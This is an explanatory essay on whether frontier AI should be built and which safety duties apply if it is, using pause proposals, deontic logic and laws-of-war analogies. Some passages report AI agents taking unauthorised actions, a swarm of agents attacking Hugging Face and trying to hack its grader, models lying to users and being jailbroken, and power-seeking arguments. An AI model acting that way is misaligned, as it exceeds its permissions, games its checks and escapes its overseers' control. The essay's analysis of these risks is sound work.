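# Whether to stop building frontier AI, and what follows if it is built anyway

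## The two questions and what stopping would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. A handful of companies do this work, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Critics have argued for years that they should stop, and by late 2026 the companies' own leaders were arguing for measures short of stopping. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to behave as people intend). He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

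The delay and the refusal to stop are consistent because they concern different questions. The unconditional question is whether anyone should build frontier AI or superintelligence, now or ever. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The conditional question is which safety practices the builders and their governments should follow, given that the building is happening. Amodei supports building and spends most of the essay on the safety practices.

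The answer to the unconditional question can depend on whether it means stopping now or never building at all, and whether it concerns today's models or superintelligence. Some statements only appear to answer it. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI declared that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that cost humanity control of its future. That ranks two outcomes but leaves open whether anyone can build superintelligence and keep control. OpenAI evidently thinks someone can, or might, because it says in the same statement that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

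A person can combine any answer to one question with any answer to the other. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's racing towards superintelligence and finds its best safety standards "woefully inadequate", yet backs several of Amodei's ideas for legislation, including independent audits of companies' risk reports and liability for the harm companies cause. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated might want building to continue under ordinary law alone. Someone else might oppose building and also think the safety practices are worthless, because none of them would contain a superintelligence. The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can sound as if he holds this last view. He pictures a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from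 90 km/h to 50, and answers, "You need to stop the car!" But he then complains that Anthropic's actual offer is nearer 85 km/h, which suggests he thinks slowing down more would be better, even without stopping.

### Three conditionals

People on every side of this debate say "if" a great deal, and they mean at least three things by it.

A request of the form "Given that companies are building it, do X" is about how to build frontier AI. Someone can make it without asking the companies to stop or taking a view on whether they are right to build. When thezvi asks for audited risk reports, he is making this kind of request.

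"Stop if a danger sign appears" is a conditional pause. The trigger is something about the technology, often a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability at which a rule takes effect. An Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as wanting to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" where safety and security have not improved to match. OpenAI proposes much the same, and would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Amodei also makes a vaguer promise. He believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on the company changing its mind, and thezvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would notice in time that it was wrong.

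"Stop if the others stop" is a reciprocal halt, triggered by what rivals do. Anthropic moved towards it in June 2026, when it said the world would be better off with a way to slow AI development or pause it for a time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company thought a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and there was a credible way to show that they had slowed. Neither statement amounts to a promise to stop once the others do.

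Under a conditional pause, a company keeps training until it sees a danger sign, even if every rival is willing to stop with it, while under a reciprocal halt it keeps training as long as its rivals do, even if its own test results are alarming. A company can commit to both rules, and its safety obligations under either one apply for as long as it builds.

The difference matters for understanding Amodei's refusal to stop, for which he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. A stop that included the authoritarian states would remove the first reason but not the other two, so his essay doesn't make clear whether he would accept a reciprocal halt. thezvi asks him to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it, and guesses that the answer is no.

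### What stops, for how long, and who decides

"Stopping" can mean several things. A halt ends frontier training with no date for resuming. A pause stops it for a set period or until a stated condition holds. Pacing means continuing at a deliberately slower rate so that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

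What stops depends on the stage at which someone intervenes. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities by learning from an enormous body of data. This takes longer and costs more than any later stage. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Each of these sustained stretches of computation is called a training run. Developers then test the model, usually start using it inside the company, and release it.

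In 2026 companies intervened at nearly all of these points. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and that it had resumed most of the reinforcement learning by 1 September. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Later that month it withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the episode among the year's safety incidents.

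Internal use is the least visible stage and perhaps the most important, because of recursive self-improvement, the repeating loop of using AI systems to build more capable ones. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to develop its successor. Holding back a release therefore does a good deal to prevent misuse by customers but nothing to slow this loop. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström compared this offer to slowing down by 5 km/h.

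The same act can be a pause at one stage of development and pacing overall. Anthropic paused pretraining for its next model but, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out, continued smaller-scale research, so the company as a whole only slowed down.

Proposals differ even more in length than in what they would stop. More than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, propose a pause of about ten years, at the other extreme from Anthropic's 14 days. Under their plan, chip makers would switch to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. People could keep using the AI they already have. A pause can also last until some condition is met, in which case it becomes a halt if the condition is never met.

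Amodei's word "infeasible" is hard to assess without knowing whose decision he has in mind. One company can stop its own training, and the events of 2026 showed that companies can do so for weeks at a time. Getting everyone to stop may be infeasible. thezvi reads the remark as being about a pause by America or Anthropic that China does not join.

A single state could also impose a moratorium at home. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's objection that this would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The ten-year plan avoids that objection by considering only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify that the other is doing so. OpenAI said in June 2026 that decisions of this kind belong to democratic governments and not to "private companies acting alone".

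An individual also faces the unconditional question, as the question of whether to work in the field at all. Amodei recalls having to ask himself this before he founded Anthropic. Deciding whether the world should stop does not settle it, because a researcher may think that everyone ought to stop and still take the job, believing that turning it down would not stop anyone else.

### The public demand to stop

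The demand reached a wide public in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565.

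The letter asked for less than many people think. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it did not call for a stop to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The FAQ also says that the total computation in a training run could serve as a rough measure of which systems were too powerful.

The letter demands an immediate, unconditional stop, but it argues for one from a conditional statement. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. The letter's response is "That point is now." In effect, it takes a conditional pause that OpenAI had half accepted and asserts that the condition is already met. Each laboratory is expected to stop even if others refuse, so the phrase about all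 key actors does not make the halt reciprocal. If the laboratories do not stop, the fallback is compulsion. A good deal of the letter also concerns what should be done given that companies are building frontier AI. The laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, for the building that came afterwards.

The letter is weakest on what should happen after six months. It says that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, but it defines the pause by length rather than by that test. The institute also admitted that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months, which the letter allows for only by asking for a pause of "at least" that long. No general pause followed. Amodei thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, because models were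 then too weak to show the failures that safety researchers needed to study. He thinks the models of 2026 do show them.

The Future of Life Institute's second attempt set no time limit. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* asks that nobody be allowed to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025. The supporters were unusually mixed, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and the Statement's web page shows 71,390 signatures.

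By the definitions above, the Statement calls for a pause, not the ban that headlines reported, because it would end when stated conditions hold, though nobody can say when that would be. In the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it more mildly still, as "a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That understates the Statement, which would forbid even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe if the public did not want it. The Statement comes closest to the conditional pause, but a conditional pause lets developers build until someone finds a danger, whereas the Statement forbids building until scientists agree that there is no danger they cannot control. It does not make anyone's stopping depend on anyone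 else's, and it does not mention the companies' obligations in the meantime for the models they are already training.

It is also vague about which systems it covers. The preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release has "most", a much lower bar that a system could clear years earlier.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the Statement, and reading the results correctly requires keeping the two questions apart. In the poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which answers the unconditional question, or at least its "now" half. A larger share, 73%, supported robust regulation, which answers the conditional question. Only 5% favoured the existing state of unregulated development. The poll does not support the summary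 given by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because that 95% would include people who wanted development to proceed as fast as possible under strict rules.

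## The logic of rules for something that should not be done

A critic can consistently say that nobody should build frontier AI and also say how its builders should contain it. Ordinary morality often combines duties in this way. You should return library books on time, and if you don't, you should pay the fine. You should not hurt a friend, and if you have, you should apologise. Philosophers call the second duty in each pair a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only once someone has broken another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that we have such duties because most people neglect their duties from time to time, and it still matters what they do next.

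People have no trouble using a ban together with a rule for those who break it, but logicians have found such pairs very hard to express in formal logic. Their failed attempts are relevant to AI because they isolate two mistakes. One is treating a duty to build safely as permission to build. The other is thinking that a ban on building cancels the duties of those who build anyway.

### Chisholm's puzzle

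The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm set out the difficulty in 1963 with a man called Jones. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. And he doesn't go. An AI company can take Jones's place:

1. The company ought not to train the model.
2. It ought to be that, if the company does not train the model, it spends nothing on containment.
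3. If the company trains the model, it ought to contain it.
4. The company trains the model.

Containment here means the security and monitoring that keep a model from doing harm outside the company's control. The first sentence is the ban. The second is a thrift rule, since without a model there is nothing to contain. The third, the containment rule, is the contrary-to-duty obligation. All four sentences could easily be true of a real company, and none seems to follow from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* requires any formal version of the puzzle to keep the sentences consistent and independent of one another.

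The usual formal system for reasoning about duties, standard deontic logic, cannot do it. The system adds one symbol to ordinary logic, O, for "it ought to be that". A statement of the form Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which all goes as it should. Write T for "the company trains the model", C for "the company pays for containment", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". (For simplicity, paying for containment and achieving it count as the same thing.) The four sentences become:

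1. O¬T
2. O(¬T → ¬C)
3. T → OC
4. T

The contradiction takes three steps.

- In standard deontic logic, O(p → q) and Op together give Oq. The ban and the thrift rule therefore give O¬C: the company ought to spend nothing on containment.
- By ordinary logic, T → OC and T together give OC: the company ought to pay for containment.
- The system rules out conflicting duties, so OC and O¬C cannot both hold. Yet both have just followed.

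One could give up the principle against conflicting duties, as some philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas would anyway, but this doesn't help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in systems of this family, a single conflict makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden. In any case, the company is doing something wrong and ought to limit the damage, which is not a dilemma.

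The contradiction more likely comes from the mismatch between the two middle lines. The O is outside the conditional in the thrift rule but inside it in the containment rule. Making them match removes the contradiction, but the rules are then no longer independent of one another.

Suppose we write the containment rule as O(T → C), "it ought to be that, if the company trains, it contains". In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Under the ban, the company trains in no ideal world, so T → C is true in all of them. O(T → C) therefore follows from the ban alone, which makes the containment rule redundant. Worse, O(T → ¬C), "it ought to be that, if the company trains, it leaves the model uncontained", follows in the same way.

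Suppose the thrift rule is instead ¬T → O¬C. The company does train, so the first half is false and the whole statement is true whether or not the second half is true. Both the thrift rule and its opposite, that a company which trains nothing ought to spend money on containment, then follow merely from the fact that the company trains.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all deontic logicians accept Chisholm's point that a plain "ought" and the if-then of standard logic cannot together express a contrary-to-duty obligation.

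The same contradiction arises in cases that involve neither Jones nor a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* repeats an example about a housing estate, adapted from the logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. There ought to be no dogs. It ought to be that, if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. The rules here concern how things ought to be, not what anyone ought to do. For AI, this means that the party with the duty to contain need not be the party that broke the ban. A government that opposed a training run from the start could still have to guard against its results.

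### Ranking the outcomes

In standard deontic logic a world is either ideal or not ideal, so the system cannot express that one bad outcome is better than another. A contrary-to-duty obligation depends on that comparison. Lewis (1974), in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic*, gives the example of a robbery. Nobody ought to rob you, so it ought not to happen that someone robs you and others then help you. But given that someone has robbed you, others ought to help.

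In 1969 the logician Bengt Hansson proposed repairing this by ranking outcomes from best to worst, an approach the philosopher David Lewis developed from 1973. A duty holds given a condition if, among the outcomes that meet the condition, all the best ones fulfil the duty. A duty with no condition holds if all the best outcomes overall fulfil it. Logicians write O(C/T) for "given that the company trains, it ought to contain".

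Chisholm's puzzle needs only four outcomes:

| Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|
| No training, no containment | 3 |
| No training, containment anyway | 2 |
| Training, with containment | 1 |
| Training, without containment | 0 |

The ban holds because the company doesn't train in the best outcome, which has rank 3. The thrift rule holds because the better of the two outcomes without training, ranked 3 and 2, has no containment. The containment rule holds because the better of the two outcomes with training, ranked 1 and 0, has containment. The company does in fact train, so the real outcome has rank 1 or 0. The three rules are consistent with that fact and with each other.

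The rules are also independent, since each can fail while the other two hold. Swapping the bottom two outcomes in the table makes only the containment rule fail, and swapping the top two makes only the thrift rule fail. Moving training with containment to the top makes the ban fail, but both conditional rules still hold.

That last change is roughly what separates Amodei from his critics. Given his hopes for safely built AI, he would presumably rank training with containment first. But he and someone who wants a permanent halt can hold the same containment rule, because it only requires ranking training with containment above training without it, wherever they rank "no training".

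The method is of limited use for AI because it ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. The table would look the same whether containment made training nearly harmless or only cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 49%. So the ranking can establish that a builder ought to contain its model, but deciding how much to give up for containment requires estimates of the probabilities and losses involved.

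The repair works as logic, though. Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gave a set of axioms that prove everything the ranking makes true and nothing else. He defended the approach against two objections but found one weakness in it. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) uses a different system, built on preferences, in which Chisholm's four sentences can also all be true together.

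### From a conditional duty to a plain one

In the best outcome in the ranking, the company does not train the model, so it spends nothing on containment. It therefore has an unconditional duty to spend nothing, which holds even while it is training. Someone could take this as advice to dismiss its security team halfway through a training run.

That would be a bad misreading, because the duty to spend nothing comes from an outcome in which the company also doesn't train. A company that trains anyway but spends nothing ends up with the worst outcome in the table. But if the company can't act on the plain duty, it is fair to ask when "if you train, contain" ever becomes simply "contain". Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, think that logicians have replied with two quite different kinds of conditional duty, each of which captures only part of how "ought" works.

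On one account, a conditional duty becomes an actual duty once its condition is met. If the company ought to contain a model if it trains one, and it does train one, then it ought to contain it. Mott (1973), in *On Chisholm's paradox*, concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one, not on a perfect world. This account immediately gives the company the right instruction, which is to contain the model. But the company still ought not to train, so in most versions of the theory it ought both to refrain from training and to pay to contain a model that wouldn't exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the "pragmatic oddity".

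Logicians who prefer the ranking often add the restriction that a conditional duty becomes a plain duty only when its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. Deciding to do wrong does not settle the condition, because the person can still change their mind. If it did, people could escape their duties just by intending to ignore them. A company that has scheduled a training run can still cancel it, so the ban applies to it in full. A company that treats its own future training as a fixed fact, perhaps because it thinks someone else would build the model anyway, needs a separate argument for doing so. Once the training is over, nobody can undo it, and the company has a plain duty to contain the model.

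A rule that applies only after the ban is broken comes too late for AI. Someone who breaks a promise can apologise afterwards, but a company has to secure its data centres before there is a model to steal. Chisholm's own example has the same timing, since Jones would telephone his neighbours before setting out. So the conditional rule has to guide the company while it can still obey the ban. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) describes conditional duties this way, as guidance for people who are not going to take some option that remains open to them. The company ought to cancel the training run, but if it isn't going to, it ought to buy the security now.

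### Gentle murder

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester made the puzzle harder by choosing a second duty that can't be fulfilled without committing the forbidden act. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder Jones, so it seems to follow that he ought to murder him gently. In standard deontic logic, if something ought to be the case, so ought anything it entails. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering him, so Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise.

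The version for AI runs along the same lines:

- The company ought not to build the model.
- If it builds the model, it ought to build it safely.
- It builds the model, so it ought to build it safely.
- Building safely entails building, so it ought to build.

Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, finds no agreement on how to solve Forrester's puzzle, which the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called the deepest paradox of deontic logic. Broadly, one can deny that the duty to murder gently ever becomes a plain duty, or deny that duties pass from an act to whatever the act entails. Joaquin takes the second approach, arguing that duties concern commands, not descriptions of events. It is a fact about events that a gentle murder is a murder, and no rule of logic lets us derive the command "murder" from that fact and the command "murder gently".

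Under this ranking, the argument fails at the earlier step. If the company builds, the best outcome is that it builds safely, but in the best outcomes overall it does not build. So the company has no unconditional duty to build safely, and none to build. It has no unconditional permission to build either, because that would require building in at least one of the best outcomes.

The ranking rule also makes the statement "given that the company builds, it ought to build" true, because every outcome in which the company builds is an outcome in which it builds. The statement is as empty as "given that Smith murders, he ought to murder", which is true for the same reason. But it could do harm if building became settled and the condition were then dropped, because the company would appear to have had a duty to build. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid this by turning a conditional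 duty into a plain one only where the agent could still act either way. After training, the company therefore has a plain duty to contain its model, since it can still do so or fail to, but no duty to have trained it, since it can no longer choose whether to have done so.

People in the AI debate make the inference from "build safely" to "build" implicitly. For example, they take a government's safety rules for frontier training as approval of the training, or a critic's request for audits as an admission that the company may carry on. thezvi asks for audited risk reports while objecting to the race towards superintelligence, and that request does not concede that the race may continue. A government can decide to permit building by issuing a licence, but the permission then comes from the licence, and the safety conditions attached to it only limit what the holder may do.

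The converse error is to conclude that because the company should not build at all, it doesn't matter how it builds. Standard deontic logic contains a formal version of this mistake. If the containment rule is written as O(T → C), the ban implies every instruction of that form to a company that trains, including the instruction to leave the model uncontained, so the ban does not distinguish between them. A ranking makes the mistake easy to see, because a ban ranks every kind of training below not training without making them all equally bad.

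Breaking a duty does not cancel it. A company that trains a frontier model breaks the ban on training, but the ban remains in force. The company must still contain the model, and containing it well does not make the training right.

An opponent of building can still reject the containment rule for a different reason, the belief that no known method would contain a superintelligence. Someone who believes this will rank building with containment and building without it as equally bad, and so will see no duty to choose one over the other. This position is respectable, but it is a claim about whether containment works. The ban doesn't support that claim, and evidence about security and monitoring could refute it without affecting the ban. The claim is also much more plausible for superintelligence than for the models companies are training in 2026.

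### Adding facts to the condition

A conditional duty can stop holding when a new fact is added, because that fact can rule out the outcomes that used to be best. In ordinary logic, a conditional still holds when facts are added. For example, if every model that a company trains is expensive, then every model it trains in winter is expensive.

Take a company that can fully contain its model by spending an extra six months on it. Its nearest rival is either years away or three months behind, and the rival has no interest in containment. With the rival years away, full containment is the better choice, as in the table above. With the rival close behind, the extra six months let the rival's uncontained model arrive first. Suppose that this would be worse than the company's finishing ahead with lighter containment, and that both of these outcomes are worse than anything in the original table.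 Then two statements are true together:

- Given that the company trains, it ought to contain fully.
- Given that it trains with a careless rival three months behind, it ought to contain lightly and stay ahead.

There is no contradiction. If the only condition is that training happens, the best outcomes are ones where the rival is distant. Adding the condition that the rival is close rules those outcomes out.

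This makes an argument from competition possible, but in the example it is sound only if the rival is close and careless, the company's lead does some good, and the lighter containment holds. If any of these is false, the original duty stands, and a company that reduces its precautions under pressure has broken it, however hard the pressure was to resist. Facts about rivals can also make the duty stricter. If the rival is close because it steals the company's work, racing ahead would only give it better work to steal, so the company ought to spend more on security.

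Added facts can change the ban too. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't train a frontier model might think differently if a worse company were certain to train one instead. So a rule of the form "if you build, do this" is incomplete until its author says which further facts would change it, and a company that chooses those facts afterwards can excuse almost anything.

### When building is optional

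So far we have assumed that the company breaks a duty by training frontier AI. Many people who defend the companies reject that assumption. They think a company may choose whether to build frontier AI, but must build it well if it does.

This view has its own puzzle, which the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017 as the all or nothing problem. Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, or you can save either one or both of them, but you will lose both your arms either way. Doing nothing seems permissible, because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could have saved the other with no further sacrifice. But if both judgments are right, it seems to follow that you ought to save nobody rather than save one child, which is hard to believe.

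Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite that loss as a reason not to save both. You ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one. Pummer objects that this rules out heroism, since nobody who makes a sacrifice for others can have gone beyond their duty. The solution also gives generous people stricter duties than selfish ones, because only people who were willing to help do wrong by holding back.

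Pummer's own answer is a conditional permission. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one. He supports this with a case in which dying horribly would let you save either a hundred children, or the same hundred and another child's foot. Nobody should tell a person who has ruled out saving the foot that they must let the hundred die.

For AI, the three options are not to build, to build carelessly and to build well. If careless building is like saving one child, a good thing that falls short of the best, then a company that isn't going to build well may still build carelessly. But Pummer also gives an example with the opposite result. You may say something nice or say nothing, but you may not say something nasty, so if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing. If careless building is like the nasty remark, worse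 than doing nothing, then a company that won't build well should not build.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a carelessly built system is better or worse than none. A carelessly built customer-service chatbot could well be better than none, but a carelessly built model that might escape its builder's control is very probably worse, because it also endangers everyone who never agreed to the risk.

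The case of the children also differs in how much sacrifice is required. Saving the second child takes no extra effort, which is why saving only one looks so bad. Building AI well does take extra effort, and sometimes months of delay. A company might offer this as an excuse for building it badly, but having to make a large sacrifice is a much weaker excuse for endangering people than for not helping them. A company that finds the sacrifice too great has a reason not to build, just as a driver who can't afford brakes has a reason not to drive.

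On this view, the rule "if you build, build well" becomes "if you won't build well, don't build." Someone who thinks all frontier training is wrong would agree, because they rank not training above training without containment. The two sides disagree only about a company that does contain its models. The first side thinks the company is within its rights, while the second thinks it is doing the wrong thing in the least bad way.

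### The laws of war

Lawyers and philosophers have long separated the question of whether to fight a war from the question of how to fight it. Michael Walzer gave the best-known modern defence of this separation in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state can fight a just war by unjust means and that an aggressor can keep to the rules, so the rules of conduct bind both sides equally. Soldiers on either side may kill enemy soldiers but may not attack civilians. The political leaders who started an unjust war are to blame for it, not the soldiers, who didn't choose it and usually fight because they are forced to or believe their country is right.

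Jeff McMahan argues against this equality, most fully in *Killing in War* (2009). He agrees that an aggressor's soldiers must spare civilians, but denies that they may kill the soldiers defending the country they have invaded, because those defenders have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. Similarly, a bank robber who shoots an armed guard can't plead self-defence on the grounds that the guard drew a gun. McMahan adds that the usual test of proportionality, which weighs the harm of an attack against the good it achieves, makes little sense for an aggressor's army, because its victory would not be a good to weigh against the harm.

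McMahan's objection applies to only one part of Walzer's code. "If you invade, spare the civilians" is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it holds whatever anyone concludes about the invasion. "If you invade, you may kill the defenders" derives a permission from a wrong, which is the mistake in the gentle murder argument. Even so, McMahan does not want the law to treat the two sides differently. Each side believes its cause is just, and no court can rule on the matter while the fighting lasts. If the law withdrew its protection from soldiers on the unjust side, each army would withdraw it from the other.

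Much of this carries over to AI. Builders and their critics won't soon agree on whether anyone should be building, and safety rules are needed before they do. A rule that a company must secure its models, test them and report accidents resembles the rule about sparing civilians, and it binds a company whether or not the company should exist. A rule that a company may impose an "acceptable" level of risk is more like proportionality, because it weighs the risk against the benefits of building. If the critics are right that those benefits don't justify the risk, then those benefits can't make any level of risk acceptable, though less risk is still better than more. So an opponent of building can fully support the first kind of rule but has good reason to be wary of the second.

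Walzer also allowed an exception that resembles the argument about a rival close behind. In a "supreme emergency", when a community faces an imminent and extreme disaster, its leaders may break even the rule against attacking civilians. His example was Britain early in the Second World War, when defeat by Nazi Germany seemed near and bombing German cities seemed the only way to fight back. He thought the exception stopped applying well before the bombing ended. A company that drops its safeguards because a rival is catching up is claiming an emergency of this kind. Its claim is much weaker, because in a race some rival is nearly always catching up and every company can say the same of the others.

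The comparison with the laws of war fails in other respects. Armies know roughly what those laws require, and a soldier can obey an order not to fire on a village. Nobody yet knows what would count as containing a superintelligence, so a rule to build one only with adequate containment may for now amount to a ban. Each side in a war also gains when the other shows restraint, whereas the people a dangerous model would harm have nothing to offer its builder in return for caution.

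Walzer's case for judging soldiers separately from their war also depends on generals and conscripts fighting a war that others chose. The executives of an AI company decide both whether to train a model and how to contain it, so they can't defend the way they build by saying that someone else made the decision to build. An engineer at the company is closer to Walzer's soldier, though an engineer can resign.

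## The argument that frontier AI should not be built now

The best-known case for a ban on building frontier AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. It argues that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like today's understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. The institute's policy researchers quote this thesis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

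An argument from there to a ban needs four premises:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence by current methods.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe.
3. A failure would be catastrophic and irreversible.
4. Stopping now would lower the risk by more than it costs.

The argument opposes building frontier AI now but does not rule out building it later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

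In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the book's argument as a safety case, which engineers use to justify running a dangerous system. A safety case divides one top claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that would defeat a claim if nobody answered them. Here the top claim is that building superintelligence with current techniques causes a civilisational catastrophe. For it to hold, four smaller claims must all be true: superintelligence is reachable, it will not be aligned with human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. These claims cover the first three premises but not the fourth.

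### Reaching superintelligence

The evidence for the first premise is that, from GPT-3 onwards, models trained with more computing power and data have scored better across a wide range of subjects. Barrett and colleagues think this trend describes the past accurately enough to reason from, but they leave open whether it will continue up to superintelligence.

The premise doesn't have to be certain, though, and the people building frontier AI largely accept it. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues worried about this a year earlier, citing forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

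Doubting that current methods can reach superintelligence weakens the case against a halt as well as the case for one. If those methods stall short of superintelligence, they won't deliver the benefits that only a superintelligence could bring, such as a cure for ageing, which are the largest that opponents of a halt can claim. A halt would then forgo only ordinary progress in AI, though that is still worth a good deal.

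Nobody knows how far today's models are from superintelligence, so an argument against building superintelligence is also an argument against building frontier AI. The draft treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares published with their book would forbid any activity that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody can tell which further step would produce it. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above a size that some models had already exceeded by 2025.

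### Making it safe

Developers create a model by running an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read from the weights what goals, if any, the model has acquired, or say with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training.

In Barrett and colleagues' reconstruction, the danger follows from this ignorance and two further claims. The first is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system pursuing nearly any goal is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it has a reason to seek both. The second is that nothing protects human survival by default. A system could endanger people by pursuing its goal without regard for them, even if it didn't hate them.

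Some of the evidence is experimental. In one study, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned behavior that matched its designers' wishes only under training conditions. Barrett and colleagues caution that such results come from narrow systems and that researchers dispute how far they apply to language models.

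Scher and colleagues base their argument on easier problems that developers have failed to solve. People can still get models to produce what their developers forbid by wording a request the right way, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. Events in 2026 made this argument harder to dismiss. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By Amodei's account, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and they also tried to hack the software grading them.

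Amodei nonetheless denies that such failures imply doom. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. In his November essay, which thezvi discusses, Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Optimists had made a more concrete point in 2023. GPT-4 seemed to handle everyday morality about as well as an ordinary adult, although earlier writers on AI risk had expected human values to be very hard to get into a machine.

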